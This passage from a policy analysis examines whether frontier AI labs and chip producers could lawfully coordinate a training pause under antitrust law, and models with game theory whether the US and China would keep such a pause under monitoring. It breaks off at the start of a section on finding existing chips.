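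A joint pause in AI training looks like a limit on output, because the members promise not to develop products they would otherwise sell. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's view that such limits are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to harm competition. The quotation comes from a 1984 case about a limit on televised college football games. The Court made an exception in that case because football teams must agree on some rules to have a product at all. It applied the rule of reason instead, but still struck down the limit.

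American courts have said less about agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the country's main carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without a trial, so no court ruled on whether such an agreement was illegal.

The Supreme Court has twice refused to accept a worthy purpose as a defence for restraining competition. In 1978 it ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for buyers. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers said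 better pay would mean better representation, but the Court held the boycott illegal per se.

### Carmakers that agreed not to do better than the law

The European Commission has punished rivals solely for agreeing to limit technical development. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group sold diesel cars that clean nitrogen oxides from the exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A car with a bigger tank can use more of the fluid between refills and clean the exhaust more thoroughly. The Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

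Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit technical development or production. The carmakers had not fixed prices or divided up customers, and the decision against them was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on limiting technical development.

The carmakers held back a technology that reduced harm, whereas a pause in AI training would be meant to prevent harm. EU law can take some account of that difference. It permits a restrictive agreement that brings enough benefits if consumers get a fair share of them, the restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains. A pause by every leading developer would have trouble meeting the last condition. The Commission also told the carmakers that they could lawfully cooperate in some ways, including standardising the AdBlue filler neck and jointly developing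 dosing software. AI developers could probably share test methods on similar grounds.

### Amodei's three steps and the lawsuit

Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed a three-step slowdown, which the law firm Holland & Knight has analysed. In the first step, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access. One candidate is METR, a research group that tests AI models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Section 1 does not restrict that commitment, because a single firm's decision is not an agreement.

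In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would coordinate with each other. They might agree that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass specified safety checks before its developer goes further. They might also limit the use of AI to improve AI, or limit training compute, which would mean competitors capping one another's training. Amodei conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The third step would bring in non-democratic governments, with inspections to verify compliance.

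Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. The four subscribers who object to an arranged slowdown sued in federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

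The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* describes the subscribers' evidence. Besides the endorsements, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on governments to support a global effort. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust (competition) law.

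To win, plaintiffs must prove an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required them to allege facts that suggest one, because rivals often act alike without agreeing to. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. Altman even said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to begin giving people confidence in its safety, which a company can do alone. Still, four rivals rarely announce on the same day that they favour a slower pace, and their private messages may contain more evidence of an agreement than their public posts.

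By early December, no reported ruling had addressed that question. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused the separation, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

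Even a weak case can worry a company's lawyers, because successful plaintiffs collect three times their loss. Suppose a court found that an agreed slowdown had reduced the value of 50 million subscriptions by $2 a month each for a year. The loss would be $1.2 billion, so the damages would be $3.6 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect the full amount from any one of the companies.

The developers also face the opposite complaint from four non-profits, which asked a California state court in November to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide. The non-profits argue that the companies are endangering public health in breach of the state's unfair competition law.

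### Whether safety cooperation needs an exemption

Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, says companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq collects his view and those of other officials. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also considers existing law sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division, said anyone at a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He pointed to a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law.

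Legal and economic arguments support this position, as well as official reassurance. Preventing a catastrophe is a lawful purpose. Buyers can't easily judge whether a model is dangerous, so a shared test could improve competition by helping them choose. Felstead adds that the danger falls mostly on people who are not party to any sale, so a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a test.

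I find this persuasive for joint testing and incident reports, where each company still decides what to train.

It fails for a promise to stop training, because the safety there comes from the lack of competition, as in the engineers' argument. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also warned against letting agencies trade competition for other social goods, because they have no expertise in doing so and safety would be followed by whatever goal became fashionable next.

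Developers that want a joint training cap therefore have reason to ask for an exemption. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The industry's request seems to have been wider. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes companies asking Congress and regulators for broad protection for a coordinated slowdown.

The phrase in that title comes from the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Suppose a developer takes in 100 a month, spends 60 on training better models and 20 on serving customers, and keeps 20. If it stops training alone, it saves 60 but soon loses customers to better models. If all the leading developers stop together, their customers have no better model to switch to, and each developer keeps 80. So a slowdown could be very profitable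 for companies with no interest in safety.

A newcomer outside the agreement could undermine it by training a better model. Ferguson's combination matters because regulation could hold newcomers back while the exemption let the leaders settle the pace among themselves. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Some smaller technology companies share the worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

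The companies could profit from a slowdown, which is a good reason to let someone else decide when it starts and ends. That possibility doesn't prove that they are insincere or that the danger isn't real.

### How the law would treat chip producers

An agreement by Nvidia and AMD to make fewer AI chips, or by the three HBM makers to make less memory, would be a plain limit on output. The memory makers would find it particularly hard to persuade a court that they meant well, because they have already been punished for one cartel and a shortage raises prices. If a production cap raised Nvidia's prices by 10% and its data-centre revenue stayed at $89 billion a quarter, its customers would overpay by about $8 billion a quarter and could claim three times that, about $24 billion, in damages.

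An agreement among chip producers to refuse sales only to frontier developers would be a joint boycott. Courts weigh the effects of some boycotts, but they are least forgiving when the firms control something the target needs to compete, as AI chip producers do.

A producer that refuses orders by itself takes much less legal risk, since firms may generally choose their customers. The exception is a dominant firm that uses a refusal to gain or protect a monopoly. Google could be accused of this if it stopped supplying TPUs to Anthropic, a competitor, and kept training Gemini. The accusation would be harder to make against ASML, which does not train frontier models. A dominant producer would also have to consider state law, since California will have its own ban on monopolisation from 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

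Producers might try to avoid an agreement among themselves by having each chip designer sign a separate contract with TSMC. Felstead considers a similar arrangement for AI developers, in which each contracts with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses. He finds it easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test would restrict another's output. If each designer signed with TSMC on the understanding that its rivals would sign too, a court could treat the contracts as a single agreement.

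Cooperation that does not restrict sales carries far less legal risk. Producers could develop a common standard for location checks, or warn each other about smuggling methods, much as companies already share technical details of cyberattacks.

### Four legal routes

| Route | What it requires | Legal risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | The firms' consent | Prosecution, triple damages, foreign cases |
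| Justice Department review | A detailed proposal before the firms act, and a favourable answer | Private, state and foreign cases |
| Statutory exemption | An act of Congress, and proof that the firms qualify | Disputes over whether they qualify, foreign cases |
| Government order to each firm | Legal authority in each producer's home country | Challenges to the order itself |

**A private agreement** is the quickest to arrange and the most dangerous. Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove to a court that the firms made an agreement. Secrecy would help the firms avoid detection but make it harder for them to check on each other. The Justice Department also offers immunity to the first cartel member to confess, which would give each firm another reason to betray the rest.

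**A Justice Department review** begins when the firms submit a written description of their plan. The department replies by letter, stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter may influence a court, but it can't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. The department would probably approve a plan to share test results, but it seems unlikely to approve a joint halt in sales. Firms that proposed a halt would also have given cartel prosecutors a written description of it.

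General guidance would spare firms some of these requests. In December 2024 the department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update. In mid-November most of the Chamber's experts still opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance or quick review letters instead. The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes, which is a different subject from cooperation between competitors.

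**A statutory exemption** would give firms a defence in court. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection, but it excludes agreements that stop members from doing other research. Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026, would go much further by protecting firms that exchange information or assistance to coordinate delays or limits on AI, including limits on training. The firms would first have to tell the Attorney General and the FTC which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost solely to address that risk.

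Chip producers might be able to use a law like this. Its definition of "assistance" includes hardware, and the clause on limiting AI does not exclude boycotts, though the clause on sharing information does. But the amendment protects exchanges between firms that are coordinating a limit, so a court might decide it doesn't cover a refusal to sell. A producer that profited from the resulting shortage would also struggle to prove that safety was its only purpose.

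A Senate bill introduced in July by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, is narrower. According to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), it covers sharing information about threats and coordinating defences, such as stopping foreign rivals from copying American models. It also covers responses to a loss of control over advanced AI but rules out boycotts. Google supports it. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Neither the exemption nor the Senate bill had become law by early December.

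**A government order** that binds each firm separately carries the least antitrust risk, because a firm that obeys the law has not agreed to anything with its rivals. Felstead thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability would largely remove the problem. The order has to be compulsory. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, so a friendly meeting with Woodward would not protect chip producers.

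The government has already given one AI developer such an order. In June 2026 it imposed an export control that made Anthropic take two models offline for almost three weeks. Because Anthropic was obeying an order, no one could accuse it of colluding with OpenAI. The dispute was instead about the government's authority. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, members of both parties asked what the order's legal basis was, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

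Export controls can also stop Nvidia from selling to a foreign buyer, but they don't cover a sale to Microsoft for a data centre in Virginia. An order against domestic sales for frontier training would need a firmer legal basis, most likely a new statute. The main bills on AI safety would not provide one, because they act on models, after a developer has bought the chips. Anthropic's draft would let a judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports.

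Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and they may be more willing to pass such a law. But President Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives Democrats 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them.

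An American statute would not fully protect ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, because American and European authorities can both pursue foreign firms whose agreements affect their markets, and neither has to honour the other's exemptions. The safest arrangement would be for the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each to give its own producers a binding order, as the United States would to Nvidia and Micron. The governments could coordinate those orders with little antitrust risk. When an American machinists' union sued OPEC for fixing the price of oil, a federal appeals court refused in 1981 to hear the case, because it would have had to judge the official acts of foreign states.

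## Testing whether rival states would keep a pause

No authority can order the United States or China to keep a pause in frontier training, the way a government can order its own chip producers to stop. Each country will keep the pause only while it expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used a formal model of a pause between a leading country and a follower to work out when keeping it would be the better choice.

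Whether rival states would keep a pause depends heavily on timing. If one country secretly resumes work on more capable AI, the other can resume too, but this is worthwhile only if it discovers the secret work early enough. The time it has to respond is called the response window. In Gan's main example, the window ends when the follower overtakes the paused leader.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

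The follower starts with the capability the leader had six months earlier. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows, and the follower relies more on its own slower research.

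In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is

*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*),

where *G* is the capability gap, *δ* is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. If diffusion at first contributes four times as much as own research, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. Nobody has measured these quantities. Gan took the lead and the catch-up time from estimates by the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion would reconcile them.

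During the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable and continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that research speed doubles only when compute quadruples, which takes a year. If the country that is behind breaks the pause later, it starts with more compute and catches up sooner. It needs 12 months if it starts at once, 8.61 months if it starts after a year of compliance, and 5.74 months if it starts after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret advance would find it before that country caught up if the advance began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

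### Four payoffs and two conditions

Gan's payoffs have the same order as those in the prisoner's dilemma above, so without monitoring both countries would advance.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan calculates these numbers by valuing a country's survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at another 4. A country that advances alone gets control, while if both pause or both race, each expects half of its value. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country in a mutual pause therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and one that advances undetected gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Each country in a race gets 0.6 ×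 (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

With monitoring, one country might discover the other's secret advance in time and resume its own development, leaving both with 1.0. If *q* is the chance of discovery within the response window, complying is at least as good as a secret advance when

2.5 ≥ 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be at least 32%.

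The chance of discovering a secret advance depends on how much the countries monitor and how long they have to find it. If monitoring would reveal an advance at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of at least one finding in *w* months is 1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ, which reaches 32% when *mw* = 0.383. To reach that chance in 12 months, *m* has to be at least 0.032, or one finding in about 31 months on average. If the window is half as long, *m* has to be twice as high.

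The second condition is that both countries accept the burden, which Gan sets at 27*m* for each. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept a burden above 1.5. That limits *m* to 0.0556, or an average of one finding every 18 months. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's response window | Findings per month needed | Payoff after monitoring costs | Better than a race (1.0)? |
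|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.638 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.491 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.299 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.044 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.699 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter a secret advance, but monitoring would cost them more than the pause is worth. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

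The end date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and the countries can keep the agreement through month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause is left that the leader would resume before a cheater could catch up, and Gan's calculation no longer applies. At twice the cost, the agreement cannot begin because it would need a window of 13.79 months, which is longer than the window ever gets. A slow response also brings the end date forward, from month 18.9 to 14.8 if the leader needs a month to restart its development, and to 10.9 if it needs two.

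Deterrence requires a 32% chance of discovering cheating in time, so a country that did cheat would escape timely discovery in about 68% of cases. That might alarm a government that thinks in terms of security, and it might reject the monitoring even though it was good enough to make cheating unprofitable. Reducing the chance of escape to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

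### When a threat to resume is believable

Monitoring deters cheating only if the country that discovers a secret advance would respond. By then the agreement has failed, and the country can either race, for a payoff of 1.0, or wait, for a payoff of 0.6. Compared with waiting, racing recovers a share of control worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but it adds 0.6 in development costs and a risk to survival valued at a loss of 0.2. The threat to resume is therefore credible, because the gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined losses of 0.8.

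The threat to resume racing if a rival breaks the pause is less credible when a race is more dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were above about 53% instead of 40%, with Gan's other values unchanged, the country that had kept the pause would rather keep waiting. Its rival could then advance without fear of a response, however good the monitoring. Scher and colleagues require both states to strongly fear superintelligence. That fear makes the pause more valuable, but beyond a certain point it also makes the threat hard to believe.

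The AI Futures Project's scenario has this problem. It assumes much higher risks than the payoffs above, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3% if both countries keep a 36-month pause. Using those figures, Gan finds that no agreement works at first. Safety research during the pause makes a later race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4. If the race carries a 28% risk instead, the threat is credible from the beginning, but each country gains so little from the pause that they will pay for enough monitoring only through month 0.1.

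In this model, a country can respond to cheating only by resuming training or waiting. Kokotajlo's remote kill switches would add a third option, because a country could use them to punish cheating without resuming its own training. That threat might be more credible against a rival whose AI the country feared, but it would bring the risk of a false alarm that Friedman describes.

### Why closer rivals have less time

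Gan keeps the six-month lag and varies the source of the follower's progress. A small follower depends on diffusion from the leader, which fades as the follower catches up. A follower with as much compute as the leader can rely on its own research, which doesn't fade and speeds up as compute grows.

| Follower, six months behind | Window at the start | Last workable date |
|---|---|---|
| 81% of initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
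| 61% from diffusion | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| No diffusion, keeps pace through its own research | 6.0 months | Never |
| No diffusion, same compute as the leader | 4.4 months | Never |

Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the main example requires. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough to start an agreement with that follower, but by the same formula the agreement would last only about five months.

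If the countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a cheater needs as much progress as it would make in the first 12 months of unrestricted development to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If it needs nine months' progress, the agreement lasts until month 5.7, and if it needs only six, the agreement never starts. Plan A would let companies in several countries catch up with the leaders before the pause, so its pause might begin between countries nearly equal in capability.

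This creates a problem for the rules on dividing chips. The equal ceiling in the earlier example would cut only the American side's chips, raising China's holdings from about a fourteenth of the American total to almost a quarter. Gan's formula without diffusion gives the capability lead the United States would need for an agreement to start, if chip ownership is treated as a guide to research compute. The required lead is about 2.4 months without the cut, 4.7 months with it, and 11.6 months if both sides have equal compute. A proportional cut would leave the required lead unchanged.

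The rule that China would probably find fairer therefore gives the United States less time to respond to cheating. But preserving the leader's advantage leaves the follower with less to gain from cooperating and more tempted to cheat. If the leader expects to win 55% of control in a race instead of half, the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9.

Payments might satisfy the follower without shortening the window. If the leader gave the follower something worth 0.1 for as long as both complied, the follower's payoff from cooperation would rise to 2.6 and the leader's would fall to 2.4. The agreement could then last until about month 22. The follower would lose the payment if it cheated, whereas extra chips would help it cheat. This favours offering money or online services rather than chips, at least while the leader is still far ahead.

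### What a limit on chip production would add

The agreement eventually fails in this model because compute keeps growing. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Limiting chip production would move that date later, so chip producers have a role in the agreement even if governments are the ones that pause.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI reports slower growth, at 2.6-fold a year. For two equal countries that need 12 months' progress to get a decisive lead, using the slower rate in Gan's formula moves the last date on which the agreement would work from month 12.4 to month 16.6. If compute stopped growing, their window would stay at 12 months and compute growth would no longer end the agreement.

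Compute would keep growing for some months after producers signed, and both this growth and better algorithms could shorten the window. A country might also have hidden capacity. Still, a production limit could do a good deal to keep a pause stable, even if it did little to stop current training. The countries would need to agree on it at the beginning, while the window was still long.

Export controls have a similar effect, but only on one side. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the growth of its research capacity instead lengthens it to 13.3 months, and halving diffusion, for example through better security at AI companies, would lengthen it to 14.9. American chip controls may therefore make a pause safer for the United States, but they also give China a grievance to raise in the talks.

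### Safety research as part of the deal

A pause makes AI safer in Gan's scenario because safety research continues. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month mutual pause reduces it to 27%, and a 24-month pause to 7%. The risk falls this much only if the first country to develop AI that surpasses top experts can protect the world from the other country's system. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%, because the other country builds its own dangerous AI with less safety knowledge.

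The follower in this scenario learns about safety half as fast as the leader. An agreement could require it to match the leader's safety research and have inspectors check that it did. For a 36-month pause, this requirement would cut the chance of catastrophe by 32%, from 2.3% to 1.6%.

Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table would lower it to 6.8% and raise the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating would become less attractive and each country would be willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months would be enough instead of 6.89, and the agreement could last until month 25.5. A follower that cheats would still catch up just as quickly, because safety research doesn't affect its speed in this model.

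Inspecting the safety programme also has a cost. Gan calculates that the agreement still lasts longer with the programme than without it if the unit cost of monitoring rises by less than 27%. Inspectors might also be unable to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, so a country could continue a project during the pause by calling it safety research.

### How much weight the dates can bear

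Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Doubling or halving one of these inputs can change the result from no agreement to one that lasts almost the whole pause, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The more reliable result is that the window shrinks as compute grows, even though neither country's AI improves. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, but the central calculations are short enough to redo by hand.

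The assumption that overtaking is decisive may be too pessimistic. In Gan's own scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But the leader resumes on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top experts, in month 39.6, because it does research much faster. The 12-month window applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance if the follower could use it for a cyberattack or to extract concessions.

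Gan holds the leader's own window for cheating constant at 12 months, but a leader's hidden compute would grow too. If the leader's advance became decisive after 12 months' worth of unrestricted progress, its window would shrink faster than the follower's, and the last workable date would be month 12.4.

Even when both conditions hold, the countries may still race. If each expects the other to cheat, pausing is worth less than the 1.0 it gets by advancing. The same payoffs determine how much trust they need. If they spend as much on monitoring as both will accept, the follower initially prefers to comply when it thinks there is at least a 36% chance that the leader will. By month 12 it needs to be 60% sure, and by month 18, 92% sure. A modest rumour of cheating would therefore be enough to end an agreement that is barely workable.

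Monitoring in the model also never produces false alarms, which were the problem in Green and Porter's account of cartels. The countries play the game once for each review date, without considering how a breach would affect later agreements. Axelrod and Keohane would expect future dealings to make cooperation easier, so this last simplification probably makes the result too pessimistic.

### What rivals know about each other

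In Gan's model, both countries know exactly how far apart they are. In reality, a leader might set its monitoring for a 12-month window after the follower had secretly reduced it to six. The chance of discovering cheating in time would then be about 17% instead of 32%, and a secret advance would be worth 2.8 to the follower, compared with 2.5 for complying. The follower would know this, but the leader would still think its monitoring was adequate.

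More knowledge can also be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how, using a model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be. Being more careful slows a team down but makes its AI less likely to cause a disaster if the team wins.

A race between two teams that want only to win shows the mechanism. Each team has a random capability between 0 and 1 and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. The team with the higher capability minus care wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of care. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team takes only as much care as its lead in capability allows. With a lead of 0.2 it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster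 is 80%. With a lead of 0.6 the chance is 40%. Averaged over all possible leads, it is 67%, higher than when neither team knew any capabilities.

Close rivals are a danger here too, as they are for Gan, but the teams have no agreement to keep. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied the question for states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). According to Gan's summary, they compare the safety choices states make with different information about each other's capabilities, and ask how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect the risk.

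Inspectors would have trouble checking whether a country is complying with a pause without also learning how capable it is, and that information can speed up a race. For example, a full count of a country's chips shows that none are missing, but it also shows how quickly the country could resume training.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. Often no level of monitoring does both. They study Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Iraq had some reason to fear inspectors. Press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

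An AI inspection could reveal to a rival where the most important data centres are, which would help the rival attack them. It could also reveal how the leader trains its models. In Gan's terms, that would speed up diffusion and so reduce the time the inspection was supposed to protect. Diffusion that is 10% faster shortens a 12-month catch-up time by about 0.6 months.

Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out this security loss. It is easy to add as a fixed loss to each country that accepts inspection. A loss of 0.3, a fifth of the gain from cooperation, would move the last workable date from month 18.9 to about month 12. A loss above about 0.64 would prevent the agreement from starting. This may be the most serious omission in the model, because nobody has measured the loss and it would be larger for a leader with valuable secrets than for a follower.

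### US-China talks after the Shenzhen summit

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, President Trump gave the American lead over China as a reason not to share, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put that lead at a year or more and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Gan's model, however, a lead of that length would make a pause easier to keep, since China would take longer to catch up.

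The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, later said its purpose was to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). An alert channel would help after an accident that one side wanted to report, but it would not reveal an advance that a government had every reason to hide.

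Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for overall relations. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

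Bessent said the same day that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI, so both countries could comply fully while training ever more capable models.

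None of these public statements mentions a limit on training, a count of chips or inspections. VOA reports that Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In the same weeks, the Commerce Department restricted access to advanced processors through data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists this restriction among the strains on the improved relationship.

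The most concrete commitment was to keep talking. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first AI dialogue in September, and the two sides confirmed another for the 27th, apparently of November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither government seems to have announced an outcome by early December.

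## Checking whether cheating would be found in time

Gan's model gives inspectors an average rate of discovery but does not specify how they would achieve it. That depends largely on whether they already know about the chips a cheater is using. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and checking what known chips are doing. They expect finding existing chips to fail first, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a cheater needs and a small group is hard to find.

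### Tracking new chips

Inspectors would record each AI chip as it left the fabrication plant, then confirm that it reached the testing plant, the packaging plant and finally a monitored data centre. If a chip went missing between stages, they would know who had it last. Governments would refuse by default to let chips or chipmaking machines leave the monitored system, and would halt production at any plant whose output inspectors couldn't track.

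Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today because there are so few plants to watch. Plants for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret, at least for the next few years. But they assess only technical feasibility. If the United States and China led the agreement, deciding who counts the chips would be much harder than counting them, because China would probably want its own inspectors, or others it trusted, inside TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

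Tracking chips reveals relatively little of the inspected party's secret information, since an inspector needs serial numbers, not chip designs or model weights. The records would still show how many chips each customer bought and where it put them. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples of the sales data instead of reading all of it.

If no new chips went missing, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

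### Finding the chips that already exist

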